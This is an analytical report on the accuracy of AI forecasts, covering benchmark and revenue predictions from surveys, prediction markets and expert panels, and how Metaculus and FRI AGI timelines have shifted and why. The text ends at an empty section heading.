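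Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey was run by AI Digest, a website about AI, and respondents came mainly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The starting scores below include results from OpenAI's o3 model where it had already set a new record.

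| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
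| Americans who name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been. It was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, although the FrontierMath score comes from the version in which Epoch later found many faulty problems. These respondents expected large gains, unlike the forecasters in the Hypermind contest, but they still underestimated the scores on Cybench and OSWorld. Some thought AI companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because they might bring scrutiny.

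Forecasts of AI's effects outside the benchmarks were less accurate. The revenue figure given to respondents was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Public concern rose much less than respondents expected. These results don't fit the idea that AI does well on tests while its economic effects lag behind.

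The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill, and a survey of newsletter readers isn't a forecasting platform. Still, it is plausible that respondents were better at forecasting benchmarks, because they had recent scores to extrapolate from and much less data on risk ratings or public opinion.

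The closest measure of the prediction markets' accuracy on AI is their score in a category that combines science, technology and health. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) takes these figures from the comparison website brier.fyi, which scores each market at the middle of its life. Polymarket has a Brier score of 0.103 and Kalshi 0.192, but these scores cover only about 28 and 37 markets respectively, and the two exchanges' markets differ. Even if the questions were comparable, the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors, assuming a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. The paper gives no separate score for Hypermind's own science and technology markets.

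Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, uses far more data to study calibration: 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. None of Le's six subject areas is AI or technology, but the results show why one can't assume that AI prices are calibrated because prices in general are. For each subject and time before resolution, Le fits this equation, where p is the price and P is the estimated chance of the event:

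logit(P) = a + b × logit(p)

A market's calibration can be described by two numbers, a and b, where the log odds of the event equal a plus b times the log odds implied by the price. If a is 0 and b is 1, the price equals the probability. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. On Kalshi, b is 1.73 for political contracts more than a month before resolution, so with a at 0, a price of 70 cents means about an 81% chance. For weather contracts in the last hour, b is 0.69, and the same price means about a 64% chance. Nobody seems to have published b for AI contracts, so readers don't know whether to adjust an AI price, or in which direction.

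### From past scores to new questions

These results are limited evidence of how well platforms forecast AI, because few questions have been scored and the errors on AI questions tend to be correlated. For example, a new language-model training method can raise scores on mathematics, coding and exam benchmarks in the same month. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, 69 questions provide about as much information about the average error as nine independent ones (69/(1 + 68 × 0.1) ≈ 8.8).

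Correlation between questions also weakens the evidence of bias. Dillon warned that his 2.5% figure assumed the questions were independent. With a correlation of just 0.05, the chance of 11 or fewer events rises to roughly 12%. The 2021 result could therefore have come from an unbiased crowd in a slow year for AI, and the Hypermind result for 2022 could partly reflect an unusually fast one. Distinguishing a lasting bias from one unexpected year requires forecasts from many different years.

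A less worrying explanation for the gap between AI scores and site-wide scores is that AI questions may be harder. One way to allow for this is to compare the crowd with a forecaster who knows only how often the events happen. In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, always forecasting the average frequency of 36.5% would have scored 0.232 on the AI questions, slightly better than the Community Prediction's 0.237. The retired Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168, so the individual forecasts contained useful information that the simple median didn't fully capture. These figures come from only about 50 resolved questions.

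Scores also depend heavily on when the analyst reads the forecast. In March 2023 the Community Prediction's Brier score over all Metaculus questions was about 0.092 at resolution and 0.126 when averaged over each question's life. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a score of 0.025 one day before resolution, when many outcomes are nearly certain. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* says that most of its author's best results on numeric questions came when people effectively knew the answer before the question closed. Such forecasts are accurate, but they don't help someone who needs to know months ahead what AI will be able to do.

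This problem affects the AI studies unequally. Dillon largely avoided it by reading forecasts early, and Prieto's scores may understate the platform's accuracy because many of the questions closed long before they resolved. However, 42 of the 111 commissioned questions had no clear resolution when he scored the rest, and many of those were presumably the long-term ones. The results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts more than two or three years ahead.

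The evidence gives some reason to trust a platform's forecast for a benchmark score within the next year more than a guess, and good reason to allow for a wider range of outcomes than the platform shows. It doesn't establish that a crowd adds much to a competent trend projection, because none of the three Metaculus studies compared the two. Metaculus keeps the history of its forecasts, so someone could test this on the AI questions that have resolved since 2024. The fairest method would take each forecast at a fixed time after the question opened and compare it with a trend line drawn from the data available that day. Counting back from the resolution date would use information that forecasters didn't have.

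## The record of expert and superforecaster panels on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared a crowd's forecasts with a simple trend line, a comparison that is missing for Metaculus. The forecasts came from superforecasters and specialists in a 2022 tournament. FRI found no evidence that their median forecasts beat the trend line, and most of the forecasters greatly underestimated progress in AI. FRI now runs a monthly panel on AI, and some of its forecasts already look too low.

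### How an invited panel differs from an open platform

The monthly panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. FRI looked for people whom policymakers might consult and listed about 4,000 computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 280 of them, or 7%, completed at least one of the first three surveys. With additions such as people whom invitees had recommended, the panel had 339 experts in November 2025. FRI puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

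FRI knows whom it invited, so unlike Metaculus, it can check how the people who accepted differ from those who didn't. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about risks from AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI weights the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly change. But weighting can only correct for differences FRI has recorded. It won't remove the bias if people who expect AI to matter a great deal are more willing to answer a monthly survey about it.

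FRI pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, and adds prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. On Metaculus, people choose which questions to answer, and most earn nothing. FRI's fixed fee doesn't depend on accuracy, but it gives busy specialists a reason to answer the dull questions too.

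The two kinds of organisation also combine forecasts differently. FRI has no need to give newer forecasts more weight, since everyone answers within the same few weeks, so it reports a median for each group. A median hides how much people disagree. For many numeric questions FRI therefore asks for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, fits a curve to each person's answers and mixes the curves. The variance of the mixture has two parts:

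total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Across LEAP's early questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variance in forecasts, and individual experts' uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. To illustrate the calculation, suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Individual uncertainty contributes 25 to the variance and disagreement contributes 100, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the total. As an example of disagreement in LEAP, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more.

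### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some due within a few years and others about the end of the century. FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was related to people's views of the long-term risks.

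The tournament's procedure included debate, which is optional on Metaculus. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before settling on their answers. FRI rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for writing reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the two groups to reach agreement by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, but in most risk categories they didn't agree. After months of discussion, they still disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause human extinction.

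Discussion moved some forecasts, possibly in the wrong direction. On a question about the computing power used for AI in 2030, the experts started well above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts during the debate, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. That question hasn't resolved, but forecasters on Metaculus badly underestimated the size of the largest AI training run in 2025, so the experts' first answers may prove more accurate.

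By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the forecasts for them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these questions were about what AI systems could do: the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages), and the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table, from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

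| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The tournament's MATH forecasts are the hardest to excuse. Participants could revise them until 31 October 2022, four months after the jump in scores that surprised Hypermind's forecasters. Steinhardt's own forecasts, made in July after the same jump, were about right for the following year.

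If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four resulted from better language models, so they count as only one or two independent surprises. The olympiad result alone still favours the experts, who gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

On all 38 questions together, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between an average participant and one who beats 57% of the others. The superforecasters presumably made up for their less accurate AI forecasts on other subjects, such as climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts'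 was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups expected too much progress, but the superforecasters expected less and so came closer. They seem to have been more cautious about new technology in general, which would also explain why their AI forecasts were less accurate.

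FRI also scored two rules that need no judgement, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a large gain. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. MATH scores fit neither description, so the comparison doesn't show that the no-change rule would do well on AI.

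Members of the public did much worse than either group, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the long-term risks, so the experts' better record on AI benchmarks is little reason to prefer their higher estimates of the risk from AI.

### LEAP's first results

FRI asks LEAP's members five or six questions about once a month. It plans to continue for at least three years, repeating some questions from the second year to see how opinions change. By July 2026 it had run ten waves. FRI doesn't appear to have published an overall accuracy score, so the evidence on the panel's accuracy comes from individual questions.

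The clearest miss is on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming-contest problems. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for forecasts of the best score on the benchmark's Hard section. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

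However, a reader points out in a comment on the same post that the test behind that result had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct solutions and 14% means about two. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems that no model had solved before. The 95% interval around a score of 33% on 15 problems runs from about 15% to 58%. The organisers also change the problems from time to time, and FRI's question depends on the highest score on any set. Forecasters should have allowed for a lucky score on one set, so 14% looks low even without assuming fast progress.

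The second early result concerns the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks and estimates how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate falls to a given level. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert three hours. When FRI's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best value was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

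The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December could still prove right, because 3.1 hours is below it. But it allowed for very little further progress in the more than seven months that remained. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over the forecast period is a doubling about every seven months. In 2025 the 50% time horizon had doubled roughly every 3.5 months, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. If the 80% horizon had kept to that pace from April, it would reach about 8 hours by the end of 2026. The median expert gave an 8-hour horizon a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months after reaching 3.4 hours, it would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, so the experts were expecting a sharp slowdown.

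Two forecasts from LEAP's first waves have fared worse, although both were for 2030. The median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by then. GPT-6 Astra has already scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, so AI has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier tiers that LEAP asked about. Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems probably accounts for part of the difference between the forecast and the scores.

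The other forecast was for private investment in AI, which Our World in Data put at $130 billion for 2024. The median expert expected $260 billion by 2030 and gave a 25% chance that it would be $175 billion or less. The Stanford AI Index figure for 2025 is already above $260 billion, even in 2021 dollars. Unless the Stanford and Our World in Data series differ a great deal, investment passed the panel's median forecast five years early.

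LEAP's rules can also keep a forecast open when something close to the event has happened. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who wants to know whether governments will step in might reasonably think the event had occurred.

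A few LEAP questions will resolve by the panel's own opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked panel members to predict which one the panel would say in 2030 had come closest. The first report presented the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a forecast of what a panel will say isn't a probability of the event. Someone might be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. FRI revised both the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*, according to a comment on the post.

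### Do forecasters systematically underestimate AI?

The panels mostly erred in the same direction on benchmarks, but not on other subjects. The table compares the panels with the public platforms and the AI Digest survey of 421 people, using only forecasts that have come due or that events have already overtaken.

| Subject | Too low | Close | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 2022 tournament on all four AI results; LEAP on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath; Hypermind on MATH and MMLU in 2022; AI Digest on Cybench and OSWorld | AI Digest on RE-Bench and FrontierMath | AI Digest on SWE-bench Verified |
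| Money | LEAP on private investment; AI Digest on AI companies' revenue | | Metaculus on technology companies' market value, slightly |
| Computing | Metaculus on the largest AI training run | | Metaculus on the fastest supercomputers |
| Attention | | | AI Digest on public concern; Metaculus on the number of research papers |

Forecasters have thus often underestimated test scores and the money going into AI, and overestimated how much attention it gets, although the errors roughly cancelled out in the Metaculus series that Prieto scored. The table has no row for AI's use at work or its share of electricity. LEAP's experts forecast both, including work hours for 2025, but FRI doesn't appear to have published any outcomes. The panel's hardware forecasts haven't come due. Its median of 92 gigawatts for the world's largest data centres in 2030 is within the International Energy Agency's projected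 range of 62 to 108, so the two may prove right or wrong together.

The benchmark forecasts may have been too low because good forecasters rely on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. In world politics, most situations don't change before a question's deadline, so people who expect little change build up excellent records. They may also expect little change in AI, where the best score on a test can double in a year. The tournament results fit this explanation. The superforecasters' predictions were further below the actual AI results than the experts' predictions were, but they were more accurate than the experts' on climate technology.

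But by the same account, people who project fast growth should avoid the error, and some didn't. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey extended the past growth of AI companies' revenue and still forecast far too little. Extending a trend gives too low a forecast when growth speeds up. The survey's starting figure for revenue was also outdated, as was a baseline in LEAP. Respondents to LEAP's question on work hours saw a figure of 2%, which the researchers who produced it later revised to a range centred on 4.1%. In a fast-moving field, the latest published figure is often old, and forecasts that start from it tend to be too low.

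General optimism about AI doesn't seem to make forecasts more accurate either. Respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected machines to outperform people at every task before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but Epoch AI found that they were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less so. Most of the survey's respondents were junior people working in AI who expected fast progress, and the survey's median forecasts were much closer to the benchmark results than those of the 2022 tournament. However, the survey's respondents were forecasting less than a year ahead, while the tournament's participants were forecasting up to three years ahead, so the comparison doesn't show which group forecast better.

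Another argument is that these errors are weak evidence about AI in general. Question writers like benchmarks on which AI scores badly, and a record score can only go up. Developers then train their models for the well-known tests. The tasks also tend to be cleaner than real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and rarely run in parallel, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines. An expert who expects slow progress might therefore be wrong about the score but right about how useful the system will be. Dillon's finding that some benchmarks on Metaculus hardly moved because nobody worked on them supports this view. Errors in forecasting revenue and investment are harder to dismiss, because companies can't raise either by training for a test, although investors can be wrong about what AI is worth.

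Selective reporting may also exaggerate the pattern. The ten waves had five or six questions each, more than 50 in total, and most are not yet due. FRI has drawn attention to the few where AI moved quickly, which are more interesting to write about than forecasts that turned out roughly right. The 2022 tournament is better evidence on this point because FRI scored all the questions that had resolved, including the ones on climate.

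The remaining explanation is chance. The four AI results in the tournament share a cause, so the superforecasters may in effect have been surprised once, by something they gave about a 10% probability, which happens to well-calibrated people one time in ten. Chance becomes a less convincing explanation as the surprises accumulate. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022, the tournament's participants did so for the next three years, and LEAP's experts have done so since 2025. These are different groups that mostly forecast different periods, though they all forecast the same kind of technology.

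People who follow AI closely have also both overestimated and underestimated its progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher said he now thought AI was less likely to automate AI research soon, because he had considered unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible and hadn't seen it. Within months, Redwood's blog reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had both exceeded expectations. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made predictions for 2026 on 14 January. About a month later, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called the ones on software engineering "much too conservative".

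Chance alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the low benchmark forecasts. Excessive caution and outdated starting points probably explain more of them, and the choice of benchmarks makes the error look more general than it is. Raising all of a panel's forecasts by a fixed amount would still be risky. As with extremizing, the correction that would have worked best in the past may be too strong for a crowd that has since changed its views, as LEAP's members have begun to do. FRI asked them in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 means the most important technology of a decade and 8 the most important of a century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

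Readers still have good reason to expect language-model benchmark scores to exceed LEAP's median forecast, possibly by a lot, when the forecast looks a year or more ahead. Forecasts of public concern about AI may be too high, as they were in the AI Digest survey, though a single question is weak evidence. The record so far gives no reason to adjust median forecasts of hiring or electricity use up or down.

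## Forecasts of general AI and the limits of long-range accuracy

In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. That spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s LEAP panel forecast AGI in 2050. The table lists the latest values of these and related forecasts. The Kalshi prices come from *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the contract's page on Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet.

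| Forecast | Date of reading | Median or probability | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| FRI experts, AGI (if before 2100) | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
| FRI superforecasters, AGI (if before 2100) | April–May 2026 | 2047 | – |
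| Kalshi, a company announces AGI | June 2026 | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | – |

The range for weakly general AI starts on 23 September 2026, a month before the reading. A past date can still be correct because the question resolves to the day a system's capabilities became public, even if Metaculus rules on it later. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system already exists, and others may not have updated their old forecasts.

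### Why the dates differ

The forecasts concern different events. FRI defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. One stubborn occupation, or a high price, could therefore delay FRI's AGI for years after AI has become better than people at most office work. Metaculus's question on the first general AI system has no price limit and covers far fewer tasks, but one of them is assembling a model car, which FRI's definition leaves out. (A footnote in FRI's post gives another definition, which requires AI to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.)

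Kalshi's contract requires a company to announce officially that it has achieved AGI, and a claim to have an "AGI-level" system doesn't count. A company could make this announcement about a fairly weak system or avoid making it about a strong one. That helps explain why traders in June gave a 64% chance to an announcement before 2029, while Metaculus forecasters gave only a 25% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by March 2029.

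Forecasts can differ widely even within one site. In February 2025, traders on Manifold gave about an even chance of AGI before 2028, according to *Forecasting AGI*. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI*, apparently from late 2025, reported that Manifold's forecast reached even odds around 2036. Manifold has many questions about AGI, so much of this gap probably comes from differences in their rules. Drew also found that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave only an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year.

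Question wording also affects specialists' forecasts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave much later dates for machines taking over every occupation than for machines outperforming people at every task. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that the researchers may have pictured people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions.

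FRI's date is also conditional. FRI first asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. FRI then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' date of 2050 is therefore not the date by which they see an even chance of AGI.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, 40% by 2045, 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. Her ordinary median is 2055. If she has to assume that AGI arrives by 2100, she divides each probability by 0.8, so the 40% for 2045 becomes 50%. Her conditional median is therefore 2045, ten years earlier, although her opinion about AI hasn't changed.

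The condition can even reverse which of two forecasters appears to expect AGI sooner. Fay thinks current methods will either produce AGI soon or never produce it. She gives it a 30% chance before 2100, with half of that chance before 2040. Gus gives it a 95% chance before 2100, with half of that before 2050. Fay's conditional median is therefore 2040 and Gus's is 2050, even though Fay gives AGI only a 15% chance of arriving by 2040 and thinks it probably won't arrive this century.

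Multiplying FRI's conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median around 2057. This conversion is rough because it treats the panel's median answers as if they were one person's beliefs, but it shows that the condition makes FRI's date look closer to Metaculus's than it is.

It is harder to tell how much the choice of forecasters matters. FRI's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their medians are only three years apart. Metaculus's two questions have about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, presumably with many in common, and the questions' different definitions lead to medians that are also about three years apart. Neither comparison explains the twenty-year gap between the FRI and Metaculus forecasts. Asking Metaculus's forecasters FRI's question would show whether the definition or the choice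 of forecasters accounts for more of that gap.

The "expert" label is not a strong reason to prefer FRI's date. 80,000 Hours points out that a specialist in one kind of algorithm can publish AI papers without being good at judging broad trends or giving calibrated probabilities. The superforecasters have shown skill at calibrated forecasting, but mostly on other subjects.

A median date also leaves out much of a forecast. On Metaculus, the middle half of the forecast for the first general AI system runs from less than three years before the median to about six years after it. For someone preparing for an early arrival, the 25% chance of one before April 2028 matters more than the median.

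Kalshi's three prices imply a strange drop in the yearly chance that a company will announce AGI. They give a 36% chance that no company does so before 2029. In that case, the implied chance of an announcement during 2029 is 7/36, or 19%. If none comes that year either, the chance for 2030 is only 2/29, or 7%. *Forecasting AGI* defends a similar pattern on Manifold, arguing that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, it may be harder than people expected. That could explain some of the drop. Traders also pay less for money they will receive later, and few may bother to correct a distant price.

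Another Metaculus forecast fits poorly with these dates. Its 357 forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. The forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other, because medians of skewed forecasts don't add up exactly and the correct sum would probably be later. Still, it would be odd for superintelligence to arrive at about the same time as a system that can assemble a model car. Different groups of people evidently produced the two forecasts without comparing them.

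### How the Metaculus dates have moved

The median forecast for weakly general AI has moved by more than two decades since the question opened in January 2020. The table combines figures from The Decoder, an AI news site, with later readings from Metaculus. The December 2024 and August 2025 readings come from two versions of the same question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

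| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | about 31 years |
| Around 2022 | October 2042 | about 20 years |
| Around 2023 | January 2026 | about 3 years |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |

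Nearly all of the movement in the forecast came in the first three years. Between December 2024 and June 2026, the forecast date moved 18 months later, so it stayed about two years away. Over the next four months, it moved nearly ten months earlier.

The median forecast for the first general AI system followed a similar path. In February 2025 it was around mid-2030, according to *Forecasting AGI*. By late February 2026 it had moved to April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised, Tested*. It was February 2033 in June, but by October it had moved to November 2030, close to where it had been 20 months earlier.

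Metaculus's pages contain little information about why the forecasts have shifted. Users can vote on "key factors" that might bring the date forward or push it back. In October 2025, the factors with the most votes on Anthony's (2020) question were a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, with 22. The second is presumably a joke. Judging by the timing, advances such as GPT-6 Astra probably account for much of the latest shift.

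A small share of forecasters can move a Metaculus median, because the site's formula gives roughly the newest 60 of 1,800 forecasts half the weight. Between June and October, the median for the first general AI system moved by 27 months, while users added only 16 comments to that question, compared with 65 on the question about weakly general AI. A few dozen active people could have caused that shift, and they might have learned something or simply been more optimistic than earlier forecasters.

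*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, written in 2026, makes this point about aggregates in general and follows individual forecasters instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, researchers at the AI Futures project, moved their predicted AGI dates later during 2025, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. Metaculus's medians moved in the same directions, which suggests that at least part of their movement came from forecasters changing their minds. The agreement doesn't show that either shift was justified, since the same news and essays may have influenced everybody.

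### Learning or instability

Good forecasters change their minds when they get new information, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance but expects to say 50% next month already has reason to say 50% now. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* therefore treats an intuition about upcoming revisions as a reason to revise immediately.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. She thinks AI has an 80% chance of managing month-long software projects by the end of 2027 if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Her overall probability for the software milestone is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 56%. Her AGI forecast should rise to 0.32/0.56, or 57%, if AI reaches the milestone, and fall to 0.08/0.44, or 18%, if it doesn't. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.56 ×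 57% + 0.44 × 18%, which equals her original 40%.

This rule applies to probabilities, and a median date can move predictably without breaking it. Suppose AGI always has the same chance of arriving in the next month, and the median wait is two years. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, the median stays two years away, so the date moves back by one month every month. This isn't a mistake, because an arrival would bring the date forward and balance the small delays. On these assumptions, the chance of no arrival in 18 months is 0.5 to the power of 0.75, or 59%, so the steady delay in the Metaculus forecast between December 2024 and June 2026 is quite compatible with good forecasting. The chance of no arrival in ten years would be 3%, so if the median were still two years away by then, it would be fair to suspect the forecasters.

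There is also a limit to how much a coherent forecast should move in total. Let p be the current probability of an event and q the next forecast, whose expected value is p. Then:

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]

The expected squared change in a forecast equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty. Because p(1 − p) is zero once the answer is known, all the squared changes, including the last step to 0 or 1, should add up on average to the initial p(1 − p). That is 0.24 for a forecast of 40%, and never more than 0.25. Each swing between 40% and 60% adds 0.04, so six swings reach the expected total of 0.24 without bringing the forecast any closer to an answer.

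By this measure, the Metaculus forecasts have moved less recently than the change in their median dates suggests. In February 2025, forecasters gave the first general AI system slightly more than a 50% chance of arriving by 8 November 2030. That probability fell to about 35% in June 2026, if probability rises evenly between the published quartiles, and returned to 50% in October. The squares of a fall of about 15 percentage points and a rise of 15 add up to about 0.045. The median moved almost three years later and then back because the forecast is so spread out that small changes in probability shift the median a long way.

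The change around 2022 was much larger. Suppose that when the median was 2042, the crowd gave weakly general AI a 10% chance of arriving by January 2026. A year later, it gave the same date 50%. A coherent forecast of 10% should later reach 50% in at most a fifth of cases, because otherwise its average future value would be above 10%. This may have been one of those cases, since AI made surprising leaps in 2022, such as the jump on the MATH benchmark. The crowd may also have been far too confident in a late date. The question was still open in January 2026, so the revised median was somewhat early, but the direction of the change looks right. If weakly general AI arrives in 2027, a median of 2026 will have been much closer than one of 2042.

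A panel with fixed members can show whether people changed their minds. Nine months after first asking about AI's importance in 2040, FRI repeated the question and compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had replied both times. About 74% had moved by no more than one point on the ten-point scale, while 15% had moved up and 11% had moved down by more than one point. New members therefore can't explain the small rise in the averages. But the larger changes went in both directions, which suggests that the people who made them disagreed about what the year's news meant or that some of their answers were unstable.

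Superforecasters changed their views more than experts did. In 2025 they most often predicted that AI would be the technology of a decade, but by spring 2026 their most common prediction was the technology of a century. Over the same period, Metaculus's forecast dates for general AI moved later. These changes don't necessarily conflict, since AI can look more important for 2040 even though it did not reach a particular milestone in 2025.

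### From one year ahead to ten

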